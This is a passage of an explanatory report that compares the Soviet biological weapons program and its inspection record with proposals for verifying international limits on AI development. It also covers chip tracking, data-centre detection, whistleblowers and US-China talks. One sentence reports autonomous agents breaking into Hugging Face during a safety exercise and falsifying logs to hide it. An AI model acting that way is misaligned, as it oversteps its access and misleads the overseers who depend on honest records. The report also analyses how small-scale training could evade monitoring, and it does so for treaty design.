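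Western governments worried that someone else would hire former weapons scientists. Iran reportedly offered them as much as $5,000 a month. The main Western response was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, founded in 1992, which paid them $400 to $700 a month for peaceful research. It concentrated on nuclear and missile experts at first. Even in 1998, only 1,055 of the 17,800 scientists on its grants, about 6 percent, came from biology.

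| Program | Period | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow science center | 1992 to early 1999 | Nearly $190 million | Research by former weapons scientists of all kinds |
| Security at Koltsovo | Late 1990s | $1.5 million | Protecting the institute's virus collection |
| American exchanges and conversion | Fiscal year 1999 | At least $20 million (planned) | Joint research and converting laboratories |
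| American biological threat reduction | Fiscal years 1997–2009 | Almost $800 million, about $100 million of it in Russia | Dismantling, security and research across the former Soviet republics |

The first three rows come from Tucker and the last from NTI. Adding the rows together would overstate the total, because the Americans ran their biological projects in Russia through the Moscow center.

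About seven-eighths of the American threat-reduction money went to countries other than Russia. Their governments had less reason to protect the old program. With American help, Kazakhstan demolished the production plant at Stepnogorsk, which Alibek had once run. On the former test island in the Aral Sea, which Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan now share, American-funded workers dug up and decontaminated anthrax that the Soviet military had secretly buried. NTI says the military buried it in 1988 in case foreign inspectors came. Leitenberg thinks the destruction of the stocks began at least a year later, so either the military got rid of some material early or one of the dates is wrong. The Russian Defense Ministry could not keep foreigners away from the evidence at these sites because they were outside Russia.

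The aid did fairly well at keeping scientists out of foreign weapons programs. By 1999 about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, many fewer than people had feared, though nobody knew how many had gone to countries that wanted biological weapons. Russian scientists told the *New York Times* that at least five colleagues had gone to work in Iran. Leitenberg concludes that the program led to virtually no proliferation.

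He also says that the aid gave outsiders access to the former Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites and assurance that these sites were now doing legitimate work. This is probably too broad, because in 2004 the US Government Accountability Office found that a lack of Russian cooperation was hindering the Pentagon's access to former weapons sites other than Koltsovo and Obolensk. The assurance is also out of date, since Russia announced in 2011 that it would leave the Moscow center and in 2012 that it would not renew the American program.

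Some conservatives in Congress opposed joint research on dangerous diseases because they thought it might keep Russian weapons teams together. Supporters replied that Russia would study these diseases anyway, and that the projects got American scientists into formerly top-secret laboratories. The supporters had the better argument for the civilian institutes, because no treaty or protest had gained as much access and their scientists had few other ways to earn a living.

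### The laboratories that stayed closed

Western inspectors never got into the Defense Ministry's three main biological institutes, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). NTI counts a fourth closed site, a military medical institute in St. Petersburg. The U.S. Treasury Department has the three main institutes on its sanctions list as a single organization, the 48th Central Research Institute.

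The Defense Ministry employed about 15,000 people in the Soviet program, fewer than half as many as Biopreparat. But it held the weapons stocks, ran the main peacetime production plants and would have used the weapons in a war. Outsiders saw a large part of the program's research but much less of the ministry's weapons work.

Money largely explains why the Biopreparat institutes opened to foreigners and the military laboratories did not. The Defense Ministry had been Biopreparat's only weapons customer, and without it the institutes had to let foreigners in to survive. The military laboratories still had the ministry's support. American officials complained that Russia kept these laboratories closed even while it accepted threat-reduction funds and wanted pharmaceutical investment at some of the same sites. Aid therefore led to access where the staff needed the money and the military did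 not object.

The ministry's refusal to let inspectors into its institutes does not prove that anybody there was making weapons. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that the institutes might be violating the treaty, preserving the knowledge of the Soviet program, doing legal defensive research, or some combination of these. The ministry also had a reason to keep inspectors out even if all the weapons work had ended in 1992. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russian officials took back Yeltsin's admission and claimed that the Soviet program had only been defensive, which old files and strains at Kirov could disprove.

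Some of that material may well survive. A Russian magazine claimed in 1998 that production records from Kirov, Yekaterinburg and several Biopreparat sites had gone into long-term storage, despite Yeltsin's order to eliminate everything related to offensive work. In 2016 Zilinskas thought it reasonable to assume that the military institutes still had the Soviet weapons strains and that government archives had the instructions for using them. Russia has never documented their destruction. If so, the evidence from the civilian sites is also less reassuring, because visitors to Koltsovo could see the work there but could not tell whether staff or materials had moved to a military institute.

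Putin added to the suspicion in February 2012 with a newspaper article that listed "genetic" weapons among those that countries would develop in the more distant future. Leitenberg treats this as a task that Putin had set the Defense Ministry. The translation Zilinskas gives reads more like a forecast, and Putin did not say that Russia would build such weapons. But the next month the defense minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, told Putin that the ministry had prepared a plan to carry out the tasks in the article. Zilinskas and Hoffman both argued that it was hard to imagine a genetic weapon that the BWC would allow.

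### The nerve-agent program

Chemical weapons scientists had kept a similar secret. While Moscow was negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspectors, a state institute in the city was developing a new family of nerve agents. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist there, had the job of keeping foreign intelligence from detecting the work. In September 1992, just after negotiators in Geneva had finished the text of the convention, he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, exposed the program in the newspaper *Moscow News*. The security service arrested Mirzayanov the following month. Prosecutors accused him of disclosing state secrets but dropped the case in 1994.

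Russia signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. The work that Mirzayanov exposed was therefore not yet illegal, unlike the biological program. But some of the same people were involved in both chemical and biological disarmament. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, a leading figure in the chemical weapons program, chaired Yeltsin's committee for disarmament in both fields.

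In 2017 the convention's inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed the nearly 40,000 tons of chemical weapons it had declared, but Russia had not declared the newer agents. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with an agent of this type in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied it. By 2022 the State Department was listing Russia among the countries that had failed to uphold the convention, according to *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022).

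If the British are right, Russia destroyed its old chemical weapons under inspection and kept a newer capability, much as the Politburo had planned in 1986 to destroy old biological stocks and keep the research. The inspectors did their job, but that job was mostly to check what Russia had chosen to declare. No member of the convention has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of an undeclared site.

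### New buildings at Sergiev Posad

In October 2024 the *Washington Post* published satellite evidence of construction at the military institute in Sergiev Posad. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the newspaper counted ten new buildings with more than 250,000 square feet of space, and several looked like laboratories for extremely dangerous organisms. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, reported that experts had seen unusually large amounts of air-handling equipment at four buildings and a tunnel connecting the site to what was probably its own small power plant. Photographs taken during construction also showed one building divided into compartments, as in a laboratory with the highest level of containment.

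The Russian military did not hide the work. In April 2024 the head of the institute had described it to the Defense Ministry's newspaper as part of the country's "biological defense system". The images are consistent with his account, because vaccine research on a lethal virus needs the same containment as weapons research. NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* suggested a possible link to the war in Ukraine, but satellite photographs cannot show why someone built a laboratory.

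In April 2024 the State Department wrote that the United States "assesses that Russia maintains an offensive" biological weapons program, as quoted by The Geopost. The department accused Russia of modernizing Soviet-era facilities that could support the program, including the institute at Sergiev Posad. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the department's April 2025 report again warned of Russian research that raised concerns about the treaty. This milder wording is the newspaper's summary and doesn't mean the department had withdrawn its earlier finding.

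American officials used to be less certain. In 2010 they saw "no indications" that Russia's research on dangerous organisms had a forbidden purpose, and in 2013 they called the purpose unclear. Their view may have changed because of new secret intelligence, worse relations with Russia, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized the 2020 edition as a whole for offering little evidence. The finding still deserves some weight, but American analysts were right about the Soviet program in the 1980s and wrong about Iraq in 2002, and outsiders cannot tell from a published conclusion alone whether it is right.

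### Russia's accusations against others

Russia denies having a weapons program and accuses the United States of running one. On 9 April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Russian Security Council, claimed that the Americans and NATO had more than 300 secretive laboratories around the world that violated the BWC. He produced no documents, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026).

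Two months later, Russia's Defense Ministry cited declassified American documents as further evidence that Ukraine had violated the treaty, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The office of Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing American director of national intelligence, had released the documents in June. In May she had announced an investigation into past American funding of 120 foreign biological laboratories, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. The ministry pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied the pathogens that cause plague, anthrax and Ebola.

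Even if the map is accurate, it does not show the purpose of the research, just as the photographs of Sergiev Posad do not show the purpose of the work there. Much of the American money for Ukrainian laboratories came from the threat-reduction program that had also paid for security at Koltsovo.

The United Nations said in March 2022 that it had no information about violations by Ukraine or the United States, and the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an inquiry that November, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* (2026). The article also quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complaining that Washington and Kyiv had not answered Russia's questions. Western governments have complained since 1992 that Russia has not answered their questions about Kirov, Yekaterinburg and Sergiev Posad.

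### What inspectors would need to see

The 1991 visits to Biopreparat showed how little a guided tour settles, so inspectors at Sergiev Posad would need to choose the rooms themselves, take samples, and compare the institute's collection of organisms with its records. They would also have to interview staff who were free to talk about secret work, and return when the answers did not match, as the inspectors did in Iraq.

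This kind of access could show fairly well whether the known institutes are working on weapons now. To find out when the Soviet program ended, investigators would need the Defense Ministry's files from the 1990s, including orders, budgets and records of what happened to the weapons strains. Zilinskas wanted Russia to open the institutes, acknowledge the Soviet program, and publicly destroy the remaining strains and instructions, but he did not expect it to. Even if Russia did all this, inspectors could not rule out a laboratory that nobody had told them about. To learn of one, they would probably have to rely on another defector like Pasechnik.

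## What the case implies for limits on AI

Researchers who design AI agreements usually take one lesson from Biopreparat, that a treaty needs inspectors. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the BWC with four other arrangements that cover nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and exports of military technology. They concluded that any international agreement on AI would probably need to be built on effective verification. They argue that the Soviet program went undetected because the BWC had no serious verification and relied on governments to report on themselves.

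That is right about the 1970s and most of the 1980s. But the program survived for more than two years after Pasechnik told the British about it, so detection was only part of the problem. Other cases in the same paper suggest inspectors often aren't the first to discover a hidden program. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty against them, and Russia protected it in the Security Council.

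*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a more recent working paper mostly by RAND researchers, argues that governments could eventually verify rules on large AI projects in six largely independent ways. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

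Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is less sure. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, and he examined 28 ways to verify a ban on research toward such AI. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem. He lists secret state projects, established companies and rogue academics as likely violators, but not a ministry that continues a program its own president has promised to end, which Yeltsin may have faced in 1992.

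### Whether a data center is easier to find than a weapons laboratory

AI has a bottleneck that biology lacks. Companies train the most advanced systems on many thousands of specialized chips, which run for months and use a great deal of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced processors. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data center. They could not have tracked the Soviet program's fermenters this way, because drug companies and breweries bought the same machines.

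Big data centers are also hard to disguise. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs large cooling towers. The computers fit into about 2,000 square meters, and buildings that small rarely have such towers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers. The software found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

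A satellite can't show what the chips are doing, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, notes that satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. A company that trained a forbidden model in the same data center it used to serve customers could hide the work more easily than Biopreparat, whose standby plants had bunkers that were hard to explain. Someone would have to check the computing itself. Baker and colleagues want to compare what operators declare with what independent devices record, but they expect that cheaters could get around the devices until researchers solve several technical problems.

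Many chips are also already in use, and nobody has a full list of their locations. Epoch AI, a research organization, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the other 4.5 million to an owner, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A government that secretly collected a tenth of those would have about 100,000 chips. Hiding that many in one place would be difficult, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule it out.

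How many chips a violator would need depends on how fast training methods improve. Researchers keep finding ways to train a system of a given ability with less computing power. Suppose that training some dangerous system takes a 300 MW data center today. If the computing power required falls threefold a year, a violator using the same type of chip and training for the same length of time would need 100 MW after one year, 33 MW after two and about 1.2 MW after five. If it falls sixfold a year, the violator would need about 1.4 MW after only three years. In both cases, that is little more than 1,000 H100s, with cooling equipment like that on a hospital or a supermarket. One of the four data centers that Clymer's software missed drew 1.2 MW.

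The actual rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the improvement had reached about fourfold a year. The table applies these rates to the 300 MW example. Its last column gives the time until the job drops below 10 MW, where satellite detection becomes unreliable.

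| Fall in compute per year | Power needed after 3 years | Power needed after 5 years | Years until below 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of Ho's range) | 50 MW | 15 MW | 5.7 |
| 2.8-fold (Ho's central estimate) | 13 MW | 1.7 MW | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 11 MW | 1.2 MW | 3.1 |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 4.7 MW | 0.3 MW | 2.5 |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of Ho's range) | 2.0 MW | 0.07 MW | 2.0 |
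| 6-fold | 1.4 MW | 0.04 MW | 1.9 |

So after five years the site could still be visible from space, or it could fit in a shipping container. The bottom rows are probably the least reliable. Scher cites research finding that several of the most important improvements give different benefits in small and large training runs, so a trend from ever larger runs may not hold for someone with fifty chips. Ho's figures also stop in 2023, before companies changed much of how they train their systems. On the other hand, the example leaves out better chips and longer training. A violator willing to train four times as long would need a quarter of the power.

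An agreement could slow the decline by banning the research behind it. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The ban would also be very hard to police. Scher cites Peter Barnett's finding that researchers developed about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

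How easily a country could hide a violation therefore depends on what the agreement limits. A cap on very large training runs partly resembles the rule that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke, because a government would struggle to find an innocent explanation for 300,000 undeclared chips. A ban on research shares the BWC's weakness, because forbidden and permitted experiments can run on the same small machine.

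The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and several colleagues, would have governments move AI chips into monitored data centers and also restrict research. Its monitoring applies to clusters as small as 16 H100s, more than 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites find reliably. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to know about the large data centers already. For the smaller ones, an international body would coordinate oversight while each government gathered up its own country's chips, so the treaty would rely on governments to police themselves at the sites outsiders are least able to see.

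### Whether AI programs would acquire defenders

The Soviet biological program gained most of its defenders after it began, whereas much of the AI lobby existed before governments had large AI programs, because private companies built the industry. Baker and colleagues describe how technology lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would give China the lead. They also found lawmakers in both countries retreating from stricter proposals. Smirnov probably made a similar argument about the Americans in 1971, but he had to make it in secret, while the lobbyists can make theirs in public, where others can dispute it.

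The state's stake is smaller but growing. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That November President Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and the national laboratories' data and computers to speed up research. China's military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to an Atlantic Council analyst in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI).

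The Pentagon contracts are small compared with what the companies spend on data centers, so for now an American president who wanted limits would probably have more trouble with the companies than with the generals. The Soviet record suggests that this could change quickly if governments moved the most advanced work into classified projects. Secrecy would shield those projects from critics, as it shielded Biopreparat. A classified AI project would also create jobs that depend on it, and the people in those jobs would brief the president on whether to continue.

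One proposal would give some officials a direct stake in the rivalry. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries could deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. An agency responsible for making those threats would have to keep finding foreign projects worth threatening. The president would also ask it whether the other side was complying with an agreement, even though the agency would lose much of its purpose if the agreement worked. Soviet military intelligence, in a similar position, gave the General Staff inflated figures for American forces. An AI agency wouldn't necessarily exaggerate too, since agencies with a stake in the answer can err in either direction. The CIA underestimated the Soviet biological program for years.

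Some evidence also points the other way. People who work on AI can publicly raise concerns about it, which nobody in Biopreparat could have done about its work without going to prison. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November 2026 warning against a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine humans controlling systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks.

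Most of the people who made these statements have suffered little for it so far. Wang asked AI researchers to behave differently, a smaller request than a law that would bind Meta. Many of the doubters also work for companies that still build the systems they warn about, much as Domaradskij stayed in Biopreparat long after he came to despise some of its leaders. But when a leader wants limits, such public dissent gives him allies and a second source of information, both of which Gorbachev lacked on biological weapons.

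### Differences between the two technologies

A broad ban on AI would take away products that people and companies already use, whereas Soviet leaders could have closed the biological weapons program without affecting any customers, because the weapons had no commercial value. Under the arrangement Scher describes, companies could keep selling their existing models, so if new development were limited they would lose future growth but not all their income. Commercial value also makes inspection more sensitive. The United States rejected the BWC protocol in 2001 partly to protect business secrets, and the design of an advanced AI model is probably worth more to a spy than the layout of most vaccine plants.

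AI is also more useful to armies than biological weapons, for which Soviet planners never found a convincing use. AI already helps with planning and with attacks on computer networks, so generals would have better reasons to fight a limit on it than Soviet generals had to fight the biological weapons ban in 1971. A military that wanted to keep its advantage could also say so openly, since no treaty forbids it from having AI.

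The United States is a far more open society than the Soviet Union was. In 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The public knew within months, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts, whereas the truth about Sverdlovsk took thirteen years to come out. China is much less open, so under an agreement between the two countries, Beijing would know more about American compliance than Washington would about Chinese compliance. But American openness has limits too, since American agencies ran the undisclosed biodefense projects of 2001 and sent Moscow the false reports about a continuing weapons program.

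Only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, can train the most advanced systems today. Inspectors can manage that number, and governments can pass laws to make companies cooperate. In 1998, for example, Congress required American chemical firms to comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But as the compute needed to train such systems falls, more groups will be able to break an agreement, many of them in countries that had no part in negotiating it.

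The most important difference may be the pace of change. BWC members began studying verification in 1991 and still had no verification system ten years later. The UN inspectors in Iraq, who had far more power than any treaty is likely to give, needed four years to get an admission. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, the same forbidden job needs only 1/81 as much compute after four years. Inspectors who worked as slowly as those in Iraq could be looking for buildings much larger than the job required by the time they got results.

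### Remedies and the Soviet record

An AI agreement could require each side to open its main sites and account for its chips before it took effect. A similar requirement in 1972 would have prevented the BWC, because Moscow would have refused. There is still a technical reason to insist on it for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors can reliably track new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. The longer governments wait, the more chips they will have to look for.

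Early inspection would also test whether a leader controls his own agencies. The Soviet military obeyed Gorbachev over the Oka missile, which foreigners could count, but stalled over the biological stocks, which they could not. If a ministry turned inspectors away before the signing, the other side would learn of the problem while it could still refuse to sign. But inspectors would mostly check what governments had chosen to declare. The draft treaty cites the 97 chemical weapons plants that members of the chemical convention declared. Members have verifiably destroyed most of those plants, but Russia did not declare its newer nerve agents under the convention.

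Most of what the West learned about the Soviet program came from two whistleblowers, Pasechnik and Alibek, rather than from inspectors. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret AI projects. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. According to *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026), the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act. The paper also looks for ways informants could credibly deny having made a report, because employers often retaliate against staff who expose them.

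But Pasechnik came forward seventeen years after the treaty was signed. Smithson describes a Soviet scientist who threw up within minutes of learning what the work was for, and writes that many others objected but did not dare to quit. They lived in closed cities left off maps. Legal protection would not have helped them unless they could reach a foreigner. An engineer in a secret Chinese project might be in a similar position. Baker and colleagues accept that the method depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

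Potential informants also have to recognize a violation. Many Soviet scientists believed that their work was defensive, and managers could likewise tell AI staff that a project is meant to defend the country's computer networks. A numerical limit on training would help, because an engineer who knows how many chips are running can tell whether the project is over the limit, whatever its stated purpose.

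A more serious problem is that AI systems may come to do most AI research themselves, as Scher expects. The Soviet program employed about 60,000 people, and two of its few defectors exposed it. A secret project staffed mainly by software would have almost no one who could defect. This makes whistleblower protection more valuable in the next few years than later, when other methods will have to replace it.

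Scher also wants leaders to declare publicly that secret AI work is a serious offense even when a superior orders it. His precedent is a 1973 directive in which the director of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A declaration like this takes almost no effort, and Yeltsin could have made one in 1992. It would have been more convincing if he had also dismissed the officers he had promised to dismiss.

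Of the possible remedies, the Soviet record most strongly supports independent assessment of threats. The men who wanted biological weapons also told the leadership that America was building them. Gorbachev had a group in the Central Committee to check the military's advice on missiles, but it didn't cover biological weapons, so he was left with Zaikov's letter. A government that limits AI would need somebody outside its AI programs and its sabotage planning to judge what rivals are doing. That person would need access to the raw intelligence, a separate budget and the ability to report directly to the head of government.

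If American and Chinese experts tested each other's models, each government would have a source of information outside its own agencies. Alibek changed his mind about the American program after he saw its sites, but by his account the Soviet program's managers wrote the summary that went to the Kremlin. The experts who run the tests should therefore also write the conclusions that leaders read.

In Russia, the program's staff got new work late, but the Moscow science center's grants to former weapons scientists cost little, and Western aid got outsiders into laboratories that protests had failed to open. AI researchers would be easier to place in new jobs. Scher estimates that the people who matter to frontier AI probably number in the tens of thousands, and their skills are in demand. Some could work on verification, since the devices that Baker and colleagues describe need chip designers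 and machine learning experts to build them and to try to defeat them.

New jobs would not persuade everyone with a stake in AI to accept a limit. The Moscow center could offer scientists several times their old pay, but no government can offer AI researchers a comparable raise, and many of them own shares that would lose value if development stopped. New work would probably still persuade much of the staff, as it did at some of the Biopreparat institutes. Investors and executives would lose more and would need some other reason to accept a limit.

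### Talks between Washington and Beijing

No agreement between the United States and China limits the development of AI. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two sides were to meet for the dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

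Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 or 11 November that the US and China expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He had earlier mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside governments, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments want to stop other people from causing these dangers, just as the British officials who drafted the BWC were thinking of other countries.

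Even the incident channel would take work to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Such a channel could still be useful. In 1979 the Soviet Union had no obligation to tell anybody about Sverdlovsk. A standing duty to report might not have made it tell the truth, but would at least have made its story about meat a specific breach.

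Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. In the version of his remarks published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control.

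TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They also have not defined what counts as a major operation. The promise has the same weakness as the BWC, because a foreign satellite cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it, and a government accused of breaking the promise could always produce an officer who says he made the decision.

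Neither the United States nor China has offered to let inspectors see its chips or training runs. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and the Chinese government objected. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. In Shenzhen Trump said people had to be careful with the technology, but he has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation". China says it wants the United Nations to play the central role.

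Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He expects talks to help mainly by improving each government's understanding of the risks. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they will also have to deal with a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
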